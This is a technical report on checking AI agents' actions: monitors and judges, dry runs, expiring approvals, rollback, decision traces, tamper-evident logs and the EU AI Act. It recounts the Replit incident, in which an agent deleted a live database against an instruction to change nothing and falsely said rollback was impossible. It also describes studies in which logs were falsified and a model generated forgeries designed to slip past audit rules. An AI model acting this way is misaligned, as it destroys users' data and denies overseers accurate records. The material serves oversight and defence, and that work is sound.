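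In simulated missions, no attack succeeded against the full monitor under its cautious blocking setting, and the monitor raised no false alarms. Each part alone and each pair of parts let a substantial share of attacks through. Four in five runs in which the monitor refused something still reached a permitted outcome.

Unlike duplicate checks, this kind of combination misses a violation if any one part fails to recognise its piece of it. If the text reader spots a disguised cargo note 90% of the time, the monitor can catch at most 90% of such flights, however exact the map and the clock are. The perfect score therefore depends on the wording of the simulated notes, and real ones may be harder to read. The researchers also say the assurance fails when tool coverage is incomplete or evidence is forged.

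### What each verdict takes as true

Every judge needs something to compare the call with, and a combined verdict is only as good as those sources.

| Verdict | What it takes as true | How that can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Google's engine: a manager approved this campaign | The user's statement in the conversation | The user is mistaken or lying |
| JevAct's code: the ticket qualifies for cancellation | The airline's database | The record is wrong |
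| JevAct's judge: the customer confirmed | The conversation | The judge misreads it |
| GLEAN: the diagnosis is probably correct | Clinical guidelines and past diagnoses | The guideline is out of date |
| Multi-aspect monitor: the aircraft carries only medical cargo | The cargo list and its notes | Somebody wrote a false list |

The first row comes from Google Cloud's guide to writing constraints. The constraint forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that her manager has approved the 50,000-dollar budget, and the engine allows the call because the conversation now documents an approval. A judge that reads only the conversation can't verify that the manager gave it, and adding a second judge that reads the same sentence wouldn't help. If the approval matters, a fixed rule should check for it in a system that the user can't write to.

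The user's words are the right source for questions of intent. When those words are ambiguous, it is better to ask the user than to have a model estimate what she meant.

### Who asked for the rollback

At 14:03 a colleague in customer support asked the operations agent to "find out why checkout is slow." At 14:10 a model judge receives this message, the agent's steps since then and the held rollback call, and estimates the probability that anyone asked the agent to change the payment service. Its estimate is 3%, below the shop's threshold of 5%, so the gate adds "outside the original request" to what the on-call engineer sees. At 14:11 she replies that the agent should only investigate for now, which includes testing version 40 against the new schema, and the rollback stays on hold. The shop doesn't run the judge on queue pauses, so the judge didn't check the agent's decision to stop incoming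 payments at 14:09.

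## Testing an action before it runs, confirming its effect and undoing it

A proposed action can pass every check on evidence, policy and intent and still have an unexpected effect, because those checks cover the reasons for the action without trying it out. Engineers therefore test a change before applying it, check the result afterwards and keep a way to reverse it.

### What each step detects

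Suppose an agent is about to raise the memory limit of a shop's search service from 2 to 8 gigabytes. A configuration check confirms that the new value is valid, and a dependency check confirms that the components the service relies on are present and compatible. A dry run submits the request to the platform without applying it. A simulation uses a model of the system to predict the change's effects. The agent can then do a limited rollout, changing one copy of the service before the rest.

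| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | Invalid values and misspelled settings | A valid setting that is wrong for this service |
| Dependency check | Missing or incompatible components | Connections that nobody recorded |
| Dry run | Requests that the platform would reject | Effects that start only when the change runs, such as emails or a shortage of memory |
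| Simulation | Likely effects on load and delay | Whatever the model omits or has out of date |
| Limited rollout | Common faults under real traffic | Rare or slow faults, and damage to shared systems |
| Execution | Errors that the tool reports | Partial effects and silent refusals |
| Confirmation | An action that ran but didn't help | Harm that nobody measures or that appears later |
| Rollback | Nothing new, but it limits the damage | Effects outside the system, such as a message a customer has read |

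Some configuration checks are stronger than others, as two systems in the edge–cloud review by Wu and colleagues show. AgentHAB uses a parser to check the syntax of the home-automation rules it writes. CollabIoT, which configures connected devices, also has a program look up the current policy and the state of the devices, so it can catch a well-formed rule that doesn't fit the devices present.

Kubernetes, widely used software for running services across many machines, has a dry-run option that validates a request without storing the change. It would probably accept the request for 8 gigabytes even if no machine had that much memory free, and the new copy of the service would wait indefinitely for a place to run. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn that dry runs can miss real side effects, and that a check may no longer match the system once the system's configuration, dependencies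 or policies have drifted.

Telecommunications engineers simulate actions on network digital twins, which are models kept up to date with data from the real network. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* points out that a twin can predict what an action would probably do but can't determine whether the action should run under current conditions. The prediction's accuracy also depends on how closely the twin matches the real network.

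A limited rollout tests a change on real traffic instead of predicting its effect, but it needs enough traffic to reveal rare failures. If a change breaks one payment in 1,000 and the first group makes 500 payments, there is a 61% chance that all of them succeed (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The group would have to make about 3,000 payments for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Limiting the group also doesn't protect other customers if the change alters a database that every customer uses.

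### How a correct decision expires

All of these tests describe the system at the time of the test, so an approved action can become wrong before it runs. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* illustrates this with a mobile network in which several AI controllers share the same equipment. Traffic is low, so the energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the radio channels that provide capacity, and an assurance layer approves the decision. Before the carrier goes off, a second controller predicts a surge in traffic and requests more capacity. Switching off the carrier is now the wrong action, although neither controller has made a mistake.

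The paper, from September 2026, therefore represents a decision as more than an action:

d = (a, α, δ),

where a is the action, α the assumptions behind it and δ the resources and other controllers it depends on. Its validity at time t is

Valid(d, t) = State(t) ⊨ α ∧ Dependencies(t) ≈ δ.

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", and ≈ means "unchanged or within acceptable limits". In the example, α includes the assumption that no other controller needs the carrier. That was true at t₀, when the layer approved the decision, but false at t₁, after the forecast. The layer can then modify the decision, for instance by lowering the carrier's power instead of switching it off. It can also delay or reject the decision, or switch the carrier back on if it is already off.

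Finding α is the hard part, and the captured context described earlier is one source for it. If the list of assumptions is incomplete, the paper would at first treat the decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. This is cautious, but traffic changes every second, so applying the rule strictly would make most decisions expire before they ran. Somebody has to decide which changes matter, and the paper offers no tested method for this, since it presents only an initial model without experiments.

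Rechecking also takes time. Some radio controllers work in cycles of 10 milliseconds to one second, and the decision, the check and the enforcement must all fit within one cycle. If the layer can't resolve a conflict in time, by default it rejects the lower-priority action and lets the other proceed.

### Measuring the gap in agents

Security engineers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. Language-model agents are prone to it because they stop to process each result before making the next call.

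In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the reference solution reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts on it without checking whether it has changed. They tested three defences, mainly with GPT-4o. One rewrites the user's request to discourage such plans, one monitors for risky pairs of calls, and one combines a risky pair into a single tool.

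| Defence | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | Plans with a gap, out of 66 | 55 | 53 |
| Fusing tools, Slack tasks | Average time between the two calls | 1.70 s | 0.07 s |
| All three | Executed runs with a gap | 12% | 8% |
| All three | Average time between the two calls | 1.77 s | 0.08 s |

The monitor alone detected only 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent planned. It assessed each pair of tools from their descriptions, without access to the user's request. The fall from 12% to 8% is a difference of about three tasks, which could be chance. It is also unclear why so many more plans than executed runs had a gap.

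Fusing the tools shortened the gap by 95%, which makes an accidental change during it much less likely. But it also removes the agent's chance to think about what it has read, so it suits checks that a program can make. Fusing can't shorten the wait for a person's approval, and a five-minute wait leaves a gap about 170 times as long as the 1.77 seconds in the experiment.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies an even shorter gap, within a single step of a browser agent. The page can change after the agent chooses a button and before it clicks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on check-to-use errors. According to the survey, the later paper found the problem in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites. There is still little evidence on how often these errors cause harm in ordinary use.

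### Approving one action in one state

Sankar and colleagues' gate ties a customer's confirmation to one proposal and one revision of the records. An approval can work the same way, with a time limit added. For a refund, the gate could store this record:

```text
action:       refund
order:        1182
amount:       80 euros
order state:  revision 7
valid until:  15:10
uses left:    1
```

The approval no longer applies if the amount in the call differs or a colleague edits the order. The time limit covers changes that the revision number doesn't reflect, such as the customer withdrawing her request by phone.

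The more often the relevant facts change, the sooner an approval should expire. If a service's configuration changes twice a day on average, at random times, the chance of a change is 1.4% within ten minutes and 49% within eight hours. An approval given in the evening is therefore a poor basis for an action the next morning.

Even a recheck immediately before execution leaves a small gap, because a colleague can issue the same refund just after the gate reads revision 7. A conditional update closes this gap because the database compares the revision and changes the order in one operation, for example "mark this order as being refunded only if it is still at revision 7". If the payment goes through an outside company, the shop can set this mark before sending the payment, so that a second agent will find the mark and stop.

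Wu and colleagues suggest a broader version called an action contract. It would state an action's preconditions, permissions and expected results, and tie them to a version of the system's state or to reserved resources. The contract is a research proposal, and they want it tested when other controllers interfere or the network splits, because it would be most useful then.

### Timeouts, retries and silent refusals

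Suppose the shop has marked the order and sent the payment request, but no reply arrives within 30 seconds. Either the request got lost and the customer hasn't been paid, or the payment went through and the reply got lost. The agent gets the same timeout in both cases. A system that records only "succeeded" or "failed" will handle one of them wrongly, so it needs a third status, "unknown".

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou list several failures of this kind. A timeout can hide a partial effect, a retry can duplicate one, and a system can deny permission without reporting an error. A remedy that seems ineffective may never have run. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) adds that a network can apply only part of a change, or switch to a fallback mode that relaxes its policies, while the service still looks healthy.

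For payments, the usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a price to 20 euros is idempotent, but adding 20 euros to an account is not. A key gives the second kind of operation the same property:

1. The gate sends a refund of 80 euros with the key `order-1182-refund-1`.
2. The payment company pays and stores the key with the result, but its reply gets lost.
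3. After the timeout, the gate sends the same request with the same key.
4. The company finds the key, returns the stored result and doesn't pay again.

The gate should create the key when it accepts the decision. If the agent creates a new key for each attempt, the payment company will treat every retry as a new refund. The company should also reject any request that reuses a key with a different amount. The protection lasts only as long as the company stores the keys, so a retry a week later may first require searching the payment records.

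To detect a silent refusal, the gate can read back the record the agent tried to change. If the agent tried to change a delivery address, for example, the gate can fetch the order and check that it shows the new address. A reply of "request accepted" is weaker evidence, because many systems accept a request before carrying it out.

When an effect can't be reversed, the system has to compensate for it with another action. Suppose an agent is exchanging a customer's blue kettle for a red one that costs 15 euros more. It charges the customer the difference, then tries to reserve the red kettle and finds that it's sold out. Refunding the 15 euros is a compensating action. It doesn't restore the earlier state exactly, since the customer's statement now shows two entries and the shop may have paid a fee. The refund can also time out, so it needs its own idempotency key. The agent could have avoided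 the refund by reserving the kettle before charging the customer.

### Whether the problem has gone away

An action can run completely and correctly without solving the problem. AIM, a system that Wu and colleagues reviewed, writes playbooks (scripts of repair steps) for faults in cloud services. In a controlled test environment, the playbooks had a task-completion rate of 71.9%, but remediation succeeded in only 25% of cases. Reporting only the completion rate would make AIM look almost three times as effective as it was.

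Other systems in the review check for recovery as part of their normal operation.

| System | What it manages | What it does after acting |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | Services on cloud and edge machines | Examines performance measurements before concluding that the service has recovered |
| E2E-REME | Applications made of many small services | Checks the state after the repair and refines the repair if necessary |
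| IntentContinuum | Computing and network resources | Keeps monitoring whether the service meets the user's target again |
| IBSM | Storage across several clouds | Keeps checkpoints from which it can recover a workflow |

ARM and E2E-REME carried out real repairs, but only in controlled test environments. ARM's tests also showed that some problems cannot be fully fixed, because machines at the edge of the network may lack the spare capacity to restore normal performance. Wu and colleagues found little production-scale evidence for agents that both act and check the result.

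A recovery check can miss a fault that returns later. If a service slows down because it gradually uses up its memory, a restart will appear to have fixed it for the first hour. The team can run one check a few minutes after the action and another once the fault would normally have returned.

### STRATUS and its undo rule

Automatic undo is older than language-model agents. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, noted that a few wrong calls to a cloud service can easily delete a disk volume in production. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply the idea to a group of agents that repair cloud services without human help. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it, try to repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair.

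STRATUS measures the severity of a fault as

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w are positive. It treats each repair as a transaction, a group of commands that it keeps or reverses as a whole.

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, with a dry run first where the tool allows one.
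3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes.
4. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

In one of the paper's illustrations, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while the service is down and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. An upgrade with a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS restores the state with severity 15. Judging the whole transaction lets the agents make repairs that must raise the severity before lowering it.

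Chen and colleagues prove that the severity visible between transactions never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To support the second assumption, STRATUS rejects actions it cannot undo or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

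Even with this guarantee, the agent can make things worse. Other agents can't see the states inside a transaction, but customers still experience them, and a payment that fails at severity 30 stays failed after the undo. Severity counts only alerts, service guarantees and machines, so if a command deletes old invoices and no alert covers them, STRATUS will keep the change. With equal weights, it would also accept a repair that clears five minor alerts but disables two machines.

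The one-writer rule covers STRATUS's own agents, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't handle other writers working at the same time. If an engineer changes a setting during a transaction, that change could be lost when the undo agent restores the earlier state. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that changes to data inside applications and interactions with outside systems are difficult to undo perfectly, and that their rules may not recognise every destructive command.

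STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two sets of simulated cloud faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench, in tests using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute much of its success on complex problems to undo, because an agent that can reverse a failed repair can safely try another. Undo is therefore worth building even where nobody expects accidents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, reports that evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from software repositories and test environments.

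### The Replit database

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin said publicly that he had told the agent to make no further changes and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

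A compulsory dry run on a separate copy of the database would have caught this error if it reported how many records the command would remove. A syntax check would have passed the command, and confirmation afterwards would have come too late to prevent the loss. The dry run would have to be a condition for access to the live database, because an agent that ignores an instruction to change nothing may also ignore an instruction to test first. The rollback saved the data only because Lemkin tried it despite what the agent had told him. Operators should practise restoring a backup before they need to, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

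### The rollback approval expires

At 14:12 the agent tests version 40 of the payment service on the shop's test database, and the dry run passes. The gate rejects the result because that database is a copy from the night before, with the old schema. The agent repeats the test on a fresh copy, where version 40 also works because the new schema still contains the old columns. At 14:16 the gate requests the on-call engineer's approval for this exact rollback, for schema revision 12, by 14:21. While she is reading the request, a scheduled job from the release deletes the old columns, and the schema moves to revision 13. She approves at 14:19, but the gate rereads the revision and blocks the rollback because the schema has changed. A new test shows that version 40 now fails. The rollback is no longer possible and payments have been waiting since 14:09, so at 14:22 the engineer has the agent restart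 the queue. The gate confirms from the queue's log that payments are moving again.

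## Recording a decision so that others can check it

In the rollback case, payments stopped from 14:09 to 14:22. Suppose the shop's finance manager asks the agent the next day why it paused the queue, and it answers, "I paused payments because the rollback was about to start." This is plausible but wrong. At 14:08 the gate had sent the agent a message that version 40 had no compatibility test, so no rollback was about to start.

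When an agent explains an earlier action, it writes a new text from whatever is in its context at that moment. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn that explanations can persuade people even when no authoritative data supports them. After an incident, the agent may give a basis for its action that the stored records can't confirm. Settling the question requires a record that the system made while the agent was deciding.

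### Evidence, decision trace and outcomes

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou divide this record into three planes. The evidence plane contains the operational data behind the decision, with its sources and times. The decision-trace plane covers how the agent got from that data to a proposed action and which checks and limits applied. The outcomes plane covers what happened afterwards, such as recovery times, repeat incidents and how often staff overrode the agent.

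The planes are useful only if identifiers link them. A shop may have an accurate file of metrics and another of agent actions, but without those identifiers nobody can tell which reading the agent used for which action.

The two authors set minimum contents for a decision trace:

- references to the evidence, including document identifiers, queries, times and search filters;
- every tool call, with its parameters, privileges, status and output, including calls that failed;
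- the checks, such as preconditions, policy evaluations and dry runs, with their results;
- the final proposal, with any stated uncertainty and a link from each claim to its evidence;
- the execution, including partial success and any rollback or monitoring that followed.

Search filters are easy to leave out of a decision record. If an agent searched only the runbooks, finding no schema change is very weak evidence that none occurred, and a reviewer can't notice this unless the record includes the filter.

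### A complete trace of a poorly supported decision

A trace is complete if it contains the linked items that someone needs to reconstruct the decision. It is sufficient if those items show that the decision had adequate support when it was made, given the risk and the time available. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou distinguish completeness from sufficiency because a complete trace can show that the agent had too little reason to act.

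In the rollback case, for example, suppose the trace of the queue pause contains the gate's 14:08 message, the rule that lets the agent pause the queue without approval, the call and the queue's confirmation. A reviewer can reconstruct every step and confirm that the agent broke no rule. But the trace also shows that the agent stopped all payments before the rollback had passed its test or been approved. The pause counted towards the rollback rule only until 14:14, so it no longer counted when the gate sent the approval request for the tested rollback at 14:16. The shop could fix this by allowing a pause only after the rollback has passed its test and been approved.

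A decision can also have good support that the trace doesn't record. If the engineer had tested version 40 on her own laptop and told nobody the result, a rollback might have been well supported, but a reviewer could not have confirmed that from the trace.

Whether the evidence for a decision was sufficient depends on what was available at the time. Version 40 failed a later test, but that doesn't make the engineer careless for approving the rollback at 14:19, because the request she saw cited a test that had passed.

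### The record of the blocked rollback

Koch and Wellbrock propose a Minimum Action-Evidence Bundle for actions with outside consequences. Its seven items are the agent's identity and authority, the policy and its verdict, the state before the action, the action with its final parameters, any approval or exception, an identifier for the effect in the outside system, and a link to the full trace. The list is untested, as are their four questions for placing rules in a gate.

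The bundle has no separate item for the evidence that justified the action or for whether the action helped. This record of the rollback that the gate blocked at 14:19 adds an item for each.

| Field | Entry | Auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Operations agent, working on the support colleague's request of 14:03. It may propose a rollback but needs the on-call engineer's approval to run one | Who acted, and on whose authority? |
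| Evidence | Test of version 40 on a fresh database copy, passed for schema revision 12; change record for version 41; checkout metrics | What supported the action? |
| Policy and verdict | Rollback policy, version 9. Blocked: the schema had changed since the test, and the queue pause had expired at 14:14 | Which rules applied, and with what result? |
| Prior state | Version 41 running, schema revision 13, queue paused since 14:09 | What was true when the gate decided? |
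| Proposed action | Roll the payment service back to version 40 | What exactly would have run? |
| Approval | On-call engineer, 14:19, for this rollback at schema revision 12, valid until 14:21 | Did the right person approve this action in this state? |
| Tool result | None, because the rollback tool never ran | What changed in the outside system? |
| Outcome | Version 40 failed a new test. Payments resumed at 14:22. The cause of the slow checkout was still unknown | What happened next? |
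| Trace link | Trace 5107, which includes the queue pause and the request of 14:07 | Where are the other steps? |

The verdict lists two failed checks, although one was enough to block the rollback. If the gate had stopped at the first failure, the shop might have dealt with the schema problem without noticing that the pause had also expired.

Koch and Wellbrock also describe an "evidence-poor" case, in which an agent waits for approval but records only a token, without the approver, the state of the system or a link for replay. If the approval field here read only "approved, 14:19", blocking the rollback would look like a malfunction. If the rollback had run, nobody could have shown that the engineer had approved it for a different schema.

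### What a record is evidence of

An auditor also has to decide how much each entry proves. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, describes what a record can support as an evidence claim with six parts. For the engineer's approval, the claim would be:

- event: the approval at 14:19;
- property: somebody recorded an approval under the engineer's identity;
- mechanism: a signed record, with its hash (a short fingerprint of the content) stored outside the shop;
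- assumptions: only the engineer can use her key, her role allows her to approve rollbacks, and the logging was working;
- limitation: the record doesn't establish that she understood the consequences or that approving was wise;
- threat: somebody later denies or alters the approval.

The trust assumptions are probably the most useful part, because an auditor can test them. If three engineers share one signing key, the record supports only the claim that one of the three approved.

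In Brömme's model, a finding that the agent followed policy is also a claim. An audit agent compares selected records with the policy and signs a finding, for example that a recorded approval preceded a privileged tool call. The finding should identify the records it covers, the policy version, and the audit agent's model and prompt, so that a later policy change doesn't alter the verdict on an earlier action. Such a finding does not establish legal compliance.

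Brömme acknowledges that audit agents also need checking. A faulty one can sign a wrong finding, and a second audit agent would need checking too. Brömme proposes separate signing keys, an independent path for capturing the audit agent's inputs and outputs, and occasional human checks of findings against the underlying records. The model comes from a working paper and has not been tested empirically, so it offers a way to state claims carefully but no evidence that using it improves audits.

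Organisations often make claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes specifying four things before anyone reads the records: the policy version, the actions and period covered, which records will be used and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The records may then support the claim, contradict it, or be insufficient to decide it.

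In Zhao's constructed example, a document agent emails a press address after a user confirms in the chat window. Company policy requires an approval from the authorization server, which issues permissions, but the server's log contains none for this email. If that log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim that every email the agent sent that month was approved. For another email, the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Zhao calls this case undecidable because the missing records may have contained an approval. Supporting the claim would require an approval for each email and evidence that the list of emails is complete.

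### Hash chains and signatures

Records can also change after the event. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and in practice any change to the text gives a different value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls, computes the hash of entry n as

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ),

where H is the hash function and rₙ is the content of the entry. If somebody edits the entry for the 14:09 pause, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later hash. A database administrator could do that, so aiAuthZ lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage where nobody can overwrite it. A digital signature adds evidence of which key produced an entry.

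Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, altered logs of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. They detected changes there by adding a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of 100 events into a single value and lets an auditor verify one event without reading the other 99. An operator could still keep two consistent versions of the log and show each to a different person. Only comparison with a hash published outside the system detected this.

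All these methods protect an entry only after it is written. The chain will still verify if an entry was false from the start or if an action was never logged.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and then made Aider's runtime falsify the log during 28 runs. In half of the runs, the runtime left out the model's reply. In the other half, it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 falsified logs still passed the hash-chain check.

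Logs can also be wrong without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several, the runtime rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of 28 logs from unmodified runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in the logs showed that the calls were missing.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and gave the altered and original versions to different readers. One language model flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

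### A second writer

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second log, written by a process the agent's runtime can't control. Theirs recorded all traffic with the model, every process the agent started and every file that changed. A program then compared the two logs. Anything only in the second log had been omitted from the agent's log, and anything only in the agent's log had been invented or altered.

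With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. On 84 unaltered logs, the check for inventions raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 logs in which SWE-agent had dropped calls. Another language model, given the rules, generated 50 inventions designed to evade them, and 35 passed because they reused genuine sentences. A one-line fix caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but the stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from a third agent.

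None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. But a shop's database, payment queue and deployment platform may already keep their own logs, and an outsider can use these instead if the agent has no permission to edit them.

Other logs also make it possible to estimate how much is missing. Brömme's coverage ratio is

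C = M/N,

where N is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number of those with a verified one. If the deployment platform shows 40 production changes by agents and the decision store has matching records for 38, coverage is 95%. N must come from an independent source. If the shop counted only the records in its own decision store, N would fall from 40 to 38 and coverage would appear to be 100%. Even a true 100% doesn't rule out actions that bypassed both systems.

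### Replaying one decision

A reviewer can use the stored inputs to run the checks again. For the blocked rollback, the reviewer runs the same version of the gate on the stored call, approval, schema revision and queue log. The gate should block the call again. If it doesn't, the record lacks an input, the gate has changed, or the recorded verdict is wrong.

The replay has to use stored values, because the live database may be at schema revision 15 by the time it runs. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou recommend keeping either an unchangeable copy of the evidence or a query that can run against an old version of the data. If the trace contains only the agent's summary of a document, the replay depends on what the agent chose to include. The replay should also use stored tool results, so it doesn't restart a server or pay a refund a second time.

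Rerunning the model is much less conclusive. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can lead to a different tool call. Even with the randomness switched off, the provider may have updated the model, or small numerical differences between machines may change one word and everything after it. Suppose a reviewer reruns the model 20 times from the state at 14:09 and it pauses the queue in 12 of those runs. The pause was then fairly typical behaviour, but the reruns don't establish why the agent did it that day. If the model never pauses the queue in the reruns, the record of the pause could still be accurate.

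The best evidence of what the model wrote is the reply stored at the time, ideally in two places. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their second log exactly.

### Storage, delay and sensitive data

Tamper-evident logging itself takes little storage or time. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, and took a median of 48 microseconds instead of 20. At 100,000 events a day, its log would grow by about 51 megabytes daily. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the system was closing a batch and signing its hash, which it could do in the background. These figures come mainly from synthetic events on one computer.

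Publishing one hash per 100 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a public blockchain worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral service. For an internal audit, they consider it enough to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

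The evidence takes far more space than the hashes. Dai and colleagues' second log needed to be about as large as the logs it checked, but in practice it was 2.78 times as large because they stored repeated copies. Copying a whole database for every proposed rollback could take much more space. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou say that extensive tracing can also slow services made of many small components.

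Traces also accumulate sensitive data. The trace of a refund may contain a customer's name, address and complaint. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy, and encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 gets three keys. aiAuthZ erases old encrypted content but keeps the hashes, so the chain can still be verified. Erasure needs care, because anyone who holds the key for a whole batch in the Flight Recorder can recreate a deleted event key. Someone can also recover short, predictable data, such as a phone number, from its hash by trying every possibility.

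Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou therefore recommend "risk-calibrated completeness", which means recording enough to reconstruct a decision without logging everything. Brömme would always record approvals, refusals, privileged tool calls and policy exceptions, and would record more when something looks unusual, such as repeated failed calls or conflicting recommendations. For the shop, the record of a ticket label might need only the call, its result and the policy version. A refund would need the whole bundle and a reference to the carrier's scan, and a rollback would also need snapshots of the relevant system state.

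People can't always predict which actions will matter. The shop considered the queue pause too minor to need approval, but the pause stopped every payment. A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed traces of all actions for a few days and delete most of them if no incident or complaint follows.

### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the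 result.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 lists no fields and doesn't require hash chains, signatures or a second writer. Zhao points out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because they don't capture failures of delegation and oversight.

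These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before that deadline, as reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates, set out in the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics;
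- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I.

The technical standards are also unfinished. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. The shop's operations agent probably doesn't, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably would, even if it ran on the same model.

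## Measuring whether the checks work

Blocking a bad action helps most if the agent then does something better. If the agent gives up instead, the organisation gets fewer violations but less finished work, and someone has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. To decide, they need results for whole tasks as well as for individual calls.

### Five measures and an example

| Measure | Formula | How it can mislead |
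|---|---|---|
| Missed-violation rate | Wrong or forbidden calls let through ÷ all wrong or forbidden calls proposed | A gate that blocks everything scores zero |
| False-block rate | Correct calls stopped ÷ all correct calls proposed | A gate that blocks nothing scores zero |
| Abstention rate | Tasks the agent stopped or handed over ÷ all tasks | It mixes sensible handovers with needless ones |
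| Delay | Time per task with checks − time without them | An average hides a few very slow tasks |
| Safe success rate | Tasks completed correctly and without a violation ÷ all tasks | It leaves out violations in tasks that failed |

To measure the missed-violation and false-block rates, someone must label each proposed call as right or wrong. The false-block rate differs from the share of blocks that are false, which depends on how rare wrong calls are.

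Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, write the safe success rate for n tasks as

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ),

where Rᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i correctly and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if it broke at least one safety rule on the way. The ordinary success rate counts only Rᵢ, so the difference between the two is the share of tasks completed with a violation.

Researchers often don't report how much delay the checks add. Dantas and colleagues compared six runtime systems in their survey, and five had no usable figure for delay. No study in the survey measured how much longer a whole task took with the checks running. Dantas and colleagues suggest setting a maximum delay and a minimum share of the organisation's rules that a system must be able to express, then choosing the qualifying system with the highest safe success rate. However, no study they reviewed reports all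 three figures consistently enough to use this method.

Suppose an agent attempts the same 100 tasks without checks and then with them.

| Result | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly, no violation | 45 | 46 |
| Completed correctly, with a violation | 15 | 4 |
| Not completed correctly | 40 | 50 |

Violations in completed tasks fall by 73%, but the safe success rate rises only from 45% to 46%. The same checks could therefore be truthfully described as very effective or as achieving almost nothing, depending on which figure is reported. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on either safe success rate is about ten percentage points, so the one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

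If each of the ten extra unfinished tasks costs 40 euros in staff time, the checks cost 400 euros and prevent 11 violations. They are worthwhile if a violation costs more than about 36 euros on average. Most wrong refunds would cost more than that, but most wrong ticket labels would not.

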